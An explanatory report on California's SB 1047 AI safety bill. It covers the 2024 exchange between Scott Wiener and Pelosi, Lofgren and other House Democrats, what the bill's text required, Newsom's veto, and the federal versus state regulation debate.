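# Scott Wiener's reply to Nancy Pelosi and the members of Congress who opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047

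## What the members of Congress said and how Wiener answered

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It applied to "covered models", mainly those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether such a model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or very costly damage (for example, from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid), take steps to prevent that harm, and be able to shut the model down. Companies that supply the computing power for training would also have had duties, as Newsom noted in the Office of the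 Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). California's attorney general could have sued developers to enforce the bill. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

Wiener, a Democrat, represented San Francisco in the state senate. According to CalMatters, he had previously been a deputy city attorney and a city supervisor. Nancy Pelosi, also a Democrat, represented San Francisco in the US House of Representatives. She was a former Speaker of the House and in 2024 held the honorary title of Speaker Emerita. She later announced her retirement, and Wiener ran for her seat. Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat from San José, was the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI.

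Members of Congress have no vote on a California bill, which the state Assembly and Senate pass and the governor signs or vetoes. A House member who opposes the bill can write letters, make statements, or try to get Congress to pass a federal law that displaces it (preemption). Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely gave the legislature her views on state bills. But in September 2018, Pelosi had appeared with Wiener at a press conference to back his state bill on net neutrality (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018).

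### Lofgren's letter and the seven-point reply

The exchange began on August 7, 2024, with a letter from Lofgren to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Lofgren wrote that she felt obliged to comment because SB 1047 had moved quickly, which she had not expected. She first argued that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped", yet the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that "does not yet exist". She objected to basing liability on such guidance, and wrote that developers had no standardized test for determining with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm.

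She also thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", while misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses were already happening or easy to demonstrate. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Much of the rest concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter (the 2024 documents mostly say "open source"). Small companies build on these models because larger ones release them for free. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would make the original developer liable for what a stranger later did with a model, so developers would stop releasing them. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could turn off at any time.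 She cited a report from the previous month in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the federal Commerce Department, advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now. She warned that companies might incorporate outside California or keep their models out of the state, citing Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe. She liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

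Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He addressed her objections under seven numbered headings, called some of her claims "factually inaccurate" and said he first learned of her concerns from her letter.

Wiener wrote that the bill dealt with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, not with science-fiction scenarios. President Biden's executive order on AI also addressed these dangers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had raised them too. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener attributed the disagreement over deepfakes and discrimination to different legislative habits. He explained that Congress often bundles related proposals into one package, while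 California legislators consider them one at a time and don't expect a single bill to cover a whole subject. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects including election deepfakes and automated decisions, and added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those as well.

Wiener responded to the suggestion that the bill was rushed by noting that he had published an outline in September 2023 and the full bill in February 2024, and that it had since passed five committees and one floor vote. He also wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had stepped in before, on data privacy, social media and net neutrality, and he thought it had a duty to do so again.

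SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them. It did not require a license, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate. Developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps if they found any, which the largest developers had already promised to do in commitments to the White House and at Seoul. Wiener rejected the claim that standards did not exist, since NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the subject. He argued that legislators would never legislate if they waited for standards to be completely clear. The shutdown requirement applied only to models still in the developer's possession, and it stopped applying once the developer released the weights.

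Wiener disagreed "strongly" that companies would leave. He said he had heard such predictions whenever California regulated, including when it passed its privacy law, and that they had always proved false. He added that moving would not help a company, because the bill's duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Under his last heading, he returned to the companies' voluntary commitments and argued that the public should not have to depend on promises nobody could enforce. He did not respond separately to Lofgren's point that an original developer might be liable for someone else's misuse of an open-weight model, or to the federal report she had cited.

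### The request for a veto

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, was the next to oppose the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* dates his statement to August 13, and Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprints the text. Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation and appreciated the bill's intention, but he expected the bill as written to be "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" and harmful to California's spirit of innovation. He wanted to start with clear labels on AI-generated products, then add stronger privacy rules to make misinformation harder to target and antitrust measures to keep people from depending on one or two platforms for information.

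On August 15, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They were Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The eight admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that appeared in Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Pelosi spoke out against the bill separately the next day.

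The eight members largely repeated Lofgren's arguments. In passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill emphasized extreme scenarios over misinformation and deepfakes. They said it would bring "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes their sentence about companies incorporating elsewhere, which is word for word the one Lofgren had sent Wiener eight days before. They also argued that developers could not completely control what people did with their products, and that certifying outcomes would be difficult without infringing users' rights, including their privacy. To guard against AI-assisted chemical,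 biological or nuclear weapons, they proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them.

That same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with substantial changes, the August amendments, some of which came from Anthropic. The amendments limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred and held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard of what a careful person would do, instead of a stricter wording. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) later confirmed that the eight had sent their letter before the bill left committee, so they were asking Newsom to veto a text that the Assembly was about to replace. Wiener's detailed rebuttal of August 11 preceded both the amendments and the request for a veto, and it defended provisions that he changed within the week.

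In a short statement that Thursday, Wiener said the Assembly would vote on a strong measure, which he had revised after hearing from people in industry, academia and government. He also repeated the line about Congress and floppy disks.

### Pelosi's statement and Wiener's answer

Pelosi published her statement on August 16, and most of it described work already under way in Washington. She said that Biden had consulted widely on AI and that both chambers had brought in academics, entrepreneurs and others early on. Congress was now considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to legislate, with a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. She said many members regarded SB 1047 as "well-intentioned but ill informed", and she called it "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual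 property. The statement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, links to Lofgren's letter and the request for a veto, both of which were about the bill before it was amended.

Pelosi referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "Godmother of AI", for a better path. Li had warned in *Fortune* on August 6 that the bill would have serious unintended consequences, stifling innovation and harming the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi added that Li had urged Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality", with more AI education, research and partnership. She also noted that the California legislature was considering many other AI proposals.

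Wiener's reply had appeared in the press by August 18, when VCPost published *California AI Bill Faces Backlash From US Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi* (2024). The reply was shorter than his letter to Lofgren and did not go through objections one by one. In the passages that The Voice of San Francisco printed, he called the bill a "straight-forward, common-sense, light-touch" measure in line with Biden's executive order. He relied mostly on the companies' own promises, saying that every large AI lab had committed to the tests that SB 1047 would require, "the same safety tests that some are now claiming would somehow harm innovation". His office said that, under the amended bill, the attorney general could act if a very powerful model caused severe harm or if a developer's negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety.

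After the amendments, the youth organization Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, gave the House members a fuller answer. *Setting the Record Straight*, by the group's vice president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, addressed all nine by name. Gandhi denied that the bill forced developers to follow NIST's guidance, which in any case NIST had begun to publish in July. If another developer spent more than $10 million on altering an open-weight model, that developer, not the original one, would be responsible for its safety. Gandhi wrote that members who thought the states should stay out of the matter could pass a federal law preempting state laws.

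### Lofgren and Eshoo on the amended bill

On August 19 Lofgren wrote again, this time with Eshoo, to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly, which had not yet voted on the bill. They attached a memo on the amendments by the Science Committee's Democratic staff. They credited Wiener with "great improvements", singling out a new public reporting requirement, and repeated their support for CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. But they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill because they thought its underlying design was wrong.

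The members of Congress repeated the familiar objections that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions. They also went further than earlier objections, arguing that if California restricted the release of a powerful open-weight model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it from there, so the law would do little to stop anyone determined to build a weapon. They were not reassured that only a few large firms would have to comply, because those firms might shape the regulation to protect their own position.

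The letter also made the fullest case for leaving AI regulation to the federal government. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had defended California's privacy laws and its special standing under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption, but they thought the federal interest in AI was large enough that the state should defer. They argued that Congress had to weigh innovation as well as harm, that the American lead over China was not secure, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. They cited their own record, including the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 with a major focus on AI risks, and concluded that SB 1047, even as amended, would be "adverse to the national interest".

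### The succession story, the votes and the veto

By then there was another explanation for Pelosi's stance. Observers expected Wiener to run for her House seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine, and Politico reported that this might be why Pelosi opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* repeats unnamed insiders' talk of a "shadow campaign" against Wiener but calls the idea conspiratorial. Pelosi denied on the radio program *Forum* that this was her reason, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. "They don't know what they're talking about", she said of Politico, and her position "has nothing to do with elections". The rivalry would not explain why the other eight members opposed the bill, or why London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's, also asked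 for more work on it before it went ahead.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the amended text by 29 to 9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Early press counts differ; KQED reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 16. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it based its rules on a model's size without considering how risky its use was. Lofgren commended him the same day and said again that the issue was one for the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then wrote to Pelosi and other opponents of the bill, asking them to take up in Congress the parts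 of SB 1047 that they had said they supported, including whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

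## What the bill's text said on the disputed points

Much of the argument between Wiener and the House members concerned the wording of SB 1047, so reading the bill settles a good deal of it. But the August amendments changed the wording after most of the letters had gone out. The final version is the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor. The sources for the older wording are the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 18 staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and an August 2 letter to Wiener in which Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, attacked the bill clause by clause.

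### Duties and thresholds

The enrolled text used average cloud computing prices to determine whether a model met the $100 million training cost threshold for coverage. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data), if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation.

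The bill counted damage of at least $500 million as critical harm if it came from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted only if they caused mass casualties. A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from other sources.

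Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and limit the risks. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, record its tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After that, it had to undergo outside audits and send the attorney general a statement every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first breach and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the breach had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

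### The August amendments and who had asked for them

Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. Many match requests in a July 23 letter in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote it. Lofgren had asked the legislature to put the bill aside and had proposed no new wording, so an amendment could at most resolve one of her objections.

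| August amendment | Had Anthropic asked for it? | Did it meet a point in Lofgren's August 7 letter? |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division (a planned new regulator); its main tasks go to the Government Operations Agency | Mostly; it wanted the agency to have fewer powers | No |
| No criminal penalties for perjury | Yes | No |
| "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance", with the quality of the safety protocol as one factor | Yes | Partly: she doubted that any test could give confidence |
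| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Partly; courts could still issue orders before any harm | Partly: she objected to liability resting on immature science |
| A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Nearly; it proposed $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater | Partly: she feared for small firms that build on open models |
| Public safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions | Yes, for the protocols | No, though Lofgren and Eshoo later praised it |

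Despite Anthropic's objections, the amended bill kept the catch-all clause on critical harm, the 72-hour deadline (Anthropic wanted 15 days) and the rule that cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

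### Startups and the $100 million line

Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". He was right about smaller companies, but the bill had no separate category for startups. Whether it applied depended on the size and cost of the model, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. A young company that spent that much on a single large model would have had the same duties as Google.

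The bill's safety duties applied to developers, and a company became a developer only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one on a very large scale. The firm's larger claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, was therefore wrong.

The opponents' objection about cost was stronger. The fine-tuning threshold in the version at the time counted only operations, as the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms. Wiener said on August 11 that the bill covered only derivative models that someone had overhauled "at significant expense", but no clause yet set a minimum expense. This omission mattered little in practice. If $100 million buys 10^26 operations, then reaching the threshold of 3×10^25 would cost about $30 million, which few small firms could afford. The omission would have mattered more as computing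 got cheaper, but the $10 million minimum later fixed it.

After the amendments, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups complained that nobody could calculate an "average market price" for cloud computing because large customers negotiate their own terms. They were right about how large customers buy computing. But the enrolled text let developers make their own reasonable estimate, so the uncertainty would have mattered only to companies close to the bill's cost threshold.

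### The shutdown requirement

On August 11 Wiener told Lofgren that the bill clearly ended the shutdown requirement once a model left the developer's possession. The text was less clear than he suggested. Under the bill's definition that summer, a full shutdown would stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener nine days earlier that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so a developer would need to be able to stop the covered model itself wherever it ran. Wiener could reasonably have replied that the bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the condition about control also applied to a copy on a stranger's computer. The Assembly committee's staff also read the bill Wiener's way and wrote that the open source community could "rest easy".

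At a public event earlier in 2024, Wiener promised to clarify this point by amendment, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on the event. The enrolled text did so by limiting the requirement to "a covered model controlled by a developer". His account of the bill therefore matched its intention on August 11 and its wording by the end of the month.

Lofgren's worry that a kill switch would discourage entrepreneurs still applied to businesses that reach a model through its developer's own servers. Even without a law, though, the developer can cut those businesses off at any time. The bill would have required developers to describe in their protocols when they would shut a model down, and to consider the disruption to critical infrastructure before doing so. Another shutdown duty went further than those discussed in either letter. If a customer bought enough computing power to train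 a covered model, the cloud company would have had to be able to shut off the machines on which that customer trained or ran its models, which could include copies of an open-weight model.

### Misuse of open-weight models

Lofgren's most serious charge was that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused its model. After the veto, Mozilla president Mark Surman went further, telling Roll Call that a developer that had run all the proper safety tests could still be liable if another party altered the model and caused harm.

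Under the enrolled text, a developer faced a penalty only if it had broken one of the bill's rules, in most cases by failing to take reasonable care, and the breach had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The duty of care covered only critical harms that the developer's model might cause or materially enable. In judging reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable for harm done by a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, because the developer's model had made no difference. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise predicted that judges would ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

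Still, a developer remained responsible after releasing its model's weights. It had to take reasonable care that derivatives of the model did not enable critical harm either, and its protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. This is hard to do with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a developer could foresee that a cheap alteration would turn its model into a useful guide to making a biological weapon, it had to find a remedy or not release the weights. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted this liability to people in exchange for the use of a model, presumably including terms in an open-weight license.

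Whether this was a flaw depends on what one thinks developers owe the public. Anthropic saw it as one of the bill's main benefits that the makers of large models "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks". Its July letter had argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse a terrorist's requests, while a laptop manufacturer can do nothing about a terrorist's use of its product. Anthropic thought the bill mostly stated existing negligence law more clearly. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed because software companies usually deal with their users by contract, and contracts tend to rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. Wiener's reply to Lofgren did not address any of this, though her objection was strongest on this point.

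Under the bill, a company that spent $120 million and more than 10^26 operations on a model and then published the weights would have had all the duties described above, with one exception. It would not have needed the ability to shut down other people's copies. If it broke the rules and harm followed, it would have faced a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation and up to $36 million for a later one, plus any damages.

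A firm that fine-tunes a covered model for $2 million does not become a developer under the bill and takes on no duties by doing so. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for such a version, and this is surely what the drafters meant. But the enrolled bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. Read literally, the $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The June wording had no dollar figure in this definition, so the gap looks like a mistake made during amendment. The original developer could not have relied on it with much confidence, because a court might still have found that the developer's own release materially enabled the harm.

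If a second firm spends $15 million on fine-tuning, it passes the $10 million threshold, but it becomes a developer only if it also uses at least 3×10^25 operations. At the original company's price per operation, $15 million buys that many operations only if the original $120 million bought at least 2.4×10^26. If the firm reaches the threshold, it has made a new covered model and needs its own protocol, tests, audits and means of shutdown, starting before the fine-tuning begins. If it falls short, its version is a derivative, so the firm has no developer's duties and the original company must take reasonable care over a model it may never have seen.

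### Standards that did not yet exist

In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that SB 1047 required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" that nobody had yet written. Under the enrolled text, a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance, which is a weaker requirement. Anthropic had quoted the word "consider" in July when describing how the bill treated guidance from state agencies, so the version Lofgren read probably used it too.

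Wiener did not make this point and relied instead on NIST's draft, which he conceded was not final. This did not answer Lofgren's complaint that developers had no standardized test for critical harm. Anthropic, which wanted a version of the bill to pass, said much the same about the science. It called safety protocols "wet clay" and reported finding many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied the policy to a product. But unlike Lofgren, it concluded that each company should write its own protocol and be held responsible if a catastrophe shows that the protocol was poor. The amended bill came fairly close to this.

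The bill did rely in one respect on rules that might not have existed in time. It required developers to hire outside auditors from January 1, 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue the regulations those auditors had to follow. For up to a year, auditors could have had only general good practice to go by when judging whether a company had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic was also uneasy about the audits and thought poor implementation could shift their focus away from the core safety questions.

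### What remained after the amendments

In their August 19 letter to the Assembly's Speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo no longer mentioned kill switches or said that firms must obey NIST. They argued that the bill would push developers toward closed models, and that small firms needed a way to comply with the same rules as large ones. They preferred a law aimed at misuse that was already common, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They also questioned where the money for CalCompute would come from. The bill's text supports their concern, since the CalCompute section would take effect only if a later budget paid for it, and even then its first product would be a report.

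Their argument that a developer could release a dangerous model from another state is harder to assess. Wiener had assured Lofgren that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, but the enrolled text contains no such condition. It defines a developer by the model it trains and doesn't mention where the training takes place. Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the same omission in the earlier version. As written, the bill covered an out-of-state release, though a court might well have refused to let California enforce it against a company with no business there.

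Gandhi, who replied to Pelosi and the eight members on behalf of Encode Justice, was correct that the shutdown requirement covered only models within the developer's control and that NIST's guidance was not mandatory. His $10 million rule for fine-tuning was too simple because it left out the number of computing operations. He agreed with the members that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation, but he saw no need to choose between addressing present and future harms. He urged them to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill.

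### The veto message

Newsom (2024) based his veto on the bill's restriction to the largest models, which both sides had treated as a protection for small companies. Wiener had told Lofgren that the restriction was deliberate, because the largest models had the greatest potential for benefit and harm. Newsom thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The enrolled text partly supports him. A model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was, and only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million training-cost threshold. But meeting Newsom's objection would have required covering the smaller developers whom the House members wanted to spare.

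He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The bill's duties did apply to a model regardless of its use. Wiener's allies reasoned that a general-purpose model can help with a weapon even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

Newsom sided with Wiener on the question of who should act. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

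In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener noted that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", but did not directly defend the size threshold. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the bill, and that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He was glad that Newsom accepted that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them, and said he would work with the governor's AI safety group in the next year's session.

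## Whether Congress had failed to act

Lofgren and Eshoo argued that California should defer to Congress, and Pelosi cited the work under way in Washington in her statement. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener that the state did not have to wait for Congress to regulate AI. Who was right depends largely on what Congress had done by August 2024 and has done since.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener made his case most fully in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He argued that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law in decades. He pointed to data privacy, the harms of social media, and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) as gaps that California had stepped in to fill, and he thought the state should do the same for AI. He wrote that he admired Lofgren's work "in the face of massive institutional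 headwinds", and said he would welcome a strong federal AI safety law that preempted SB 1047.

If Wiener was right about Congress, he had a good reply to anyone who wanted California to leave AI regulation to the federal government, but not to Lofgren's claim that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a law. That claim would count equally against a federal law, so anyone who held both views was in effect asking for no binding rules from either government for the time being.

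California had a mixed record of filling gaps in federal regulation. In 2018 it passed a privacy law and Wiener's net neutrality law, the latter after the first Trump administration had rolled back the federal rules. Wiener later told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that passing the net neutrality law had been a "brutal fight" with the telecom and cable companies. Both laws survived, but in 2023 a federal judge blocked the state's law on how online services treat children.

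### The floppy-disk line

Wiener's best-known sentence on the subject has two versions. In his letter of August 11, he wrote that Congress had passed no major technology "legislation" since computers used floppy disks. In his statement four days later, which Government Technology reprinted, he used the word "regulation" instead.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 contradicts the first version. It provided more than $50 billion for making and researching semiconductors, and it would be odd to deny that this was major technology legislation. The act is much weaker evidence against the second version, because it mainly pays companies to build factories. Its limits on what companies may build in China apply only to those that take the money.

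The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) both regulate technology companies. COPPA requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The DMCA bans tools for breaking copy protection and shields websites from copyright claims if they remove infringing material on request. Both became law in October 1998, when most personal computers still had floppy drives, so they fit Wiener's claim. Congress has passed binding laws since then, including one on spam email in 2003 and one in 2018 that exposed websites to liability for promoting prostitution or aiding sex trafficking. These are narrower than COPPA or the DMCA, and arguably neither was major. The TikTok law of April 2024, Wiener's exception, was not quite a ban, because the app could stay in the American market if its Chinese owner sold it.

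So the line is a fair exaggeration about regulation and wrong about legislation in general.

Wiener's three examples were better supported. On social media, the Senate passed a children's safety bill 91 to 3 less than two weeks before his letter, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. On net neutrality, Congress could have settled the matter at any point by passing a law, but it never did. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

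The history of privacy legislation is more awkward for both sides. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced much of California's privacy law, and the two votes against it came from Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, who both later signed the request to veto SB 1047. Pelosi, then Speaker, objected that it protected Californians less well than their own state's law, and it never reached the House floor. Wiener was right that Congress had failed to act, but one reason was that California's members were protecting a state law. Pelosi had also supported Wiener's net neutrality bill in 2018. In 2024 she and her colleagues were asking California to give way on AI, although they had opposed a federal bill that would have overridden its privacy law.

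### What Washington had done about AI

The House members could point to a good deal of federal work on AI itself. In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren cited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which her committee had written. The act coordinated federal research and required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. Lofgren and Eshoo added that they had supported the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, and facilities at NIST for testing AI. The House task force under Lieu and Obernolte had met with dozens of experts.

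Nearly all of this was research, funding or advice. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves described their achievement as laws "analyzing the risks of AI to the public" and wrote that Congress and federal agencies were "contemplating" further rules.

| Federal measure | What it did | Safety duties for developers of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Coordinated research and commissioned the NIST framework | None |
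| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Funded semiconductors and research | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Advised organizations on managing AI risks | None; voluntary |
| Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | Set federal AI policy and required reports on very large models | Yes: reporting training plans and safety test results, until January 2025 |
| House task force report (December 2024) | Made 89 recommendations to Congress | None |
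| Take It Down Act (2025) | Banned publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and made platforms remove them | None |

Biden's executive order was the exception, but Congress did not write it. The order used the existing Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and to share the results of their safety tests. In August 2024, the members could therefore fairly say that the federal government was not idle. But the order did not require developers to withhold a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have, and a later president could cancel it immediately.

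### The case for one national rule

The members had a serious argument that did not depend on how much Congress had done. A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a strict law in a large state can in practice apply nationwide, although people elsewhere had no vote on it. If many states legislate, a company may face conflicting duties for the same product. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (MultiState, 2025) counted 1,071 AI bills across all 50 states. Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the number shows why companies worry about a patchwork of state laws. National security and agreements with other countries are also federal responsibilities, as Lofgren and Eshoo had stressed.

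Wiener told Mission Local that "in an ideal world" the country would have federal AI standards. He disagreed about what California should do in the meantime. Waiting was the greater risk, because Congress could displace a California law if it later passed a good one, but if California waited and Congress did nothing, there would be no law at all.

This reasoning is weaker if the state law is bad. A Congress too divided to regulate AI may also be too divided to undo a state's mistake, as the events of 2025 suggest. Gandhi, the SB 1047 supporter who told the members they could always preempt the states, was right about their powers but made preemption sound easier than it is.

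### After the veto

On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". That week Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported new calls for federal regulation, including the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation to Pelosi and other opponents of the bill. The group asked for whistleblower protections, which these members already supported. MacKenzie reported that the group called the protections urgent because nondisclosure agreements were stopping employees of AI companies from warning federal officials about risks.

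Congress moved slowly on another modest request, to authorize the US AI Safety Institute by law. The executive branch had set up the institute within NIST to study and test advanced models, but Congress had never passed a law providing for it. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have done so. That October the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ITI and ARI 2024) urged congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the session ended. The institute imposed no duties on anyone and had support from part of the industry, but Congress adjourned without passing the bill.

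The task force published its report in December 2024. It recommended that Congress move step by step and rely on existing agencies to regulate their own sectors. It mainly advised further study of preemption. The report had no legal force and settled little of what had divided Wiener and the House members.

Then President Trump took office and repealed Biden's order within hours. That removed the only binding federal requirement aimed at the largest models. Wiener told Playbook, in *A State's Issue*, that the new administration did not believe in regulating technology companies, so protecting the public was "going to have to happen at the state level". Jerry McNerney, a state senator who had co-chaired the AI Caucus in Congress, also thought California had to "fill the void". Lofgren and Pelosi could not have known in August 2024 who would win the election, but their case had relied on an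 executive order whose survival depended on the result.

### Attempts to stop the states

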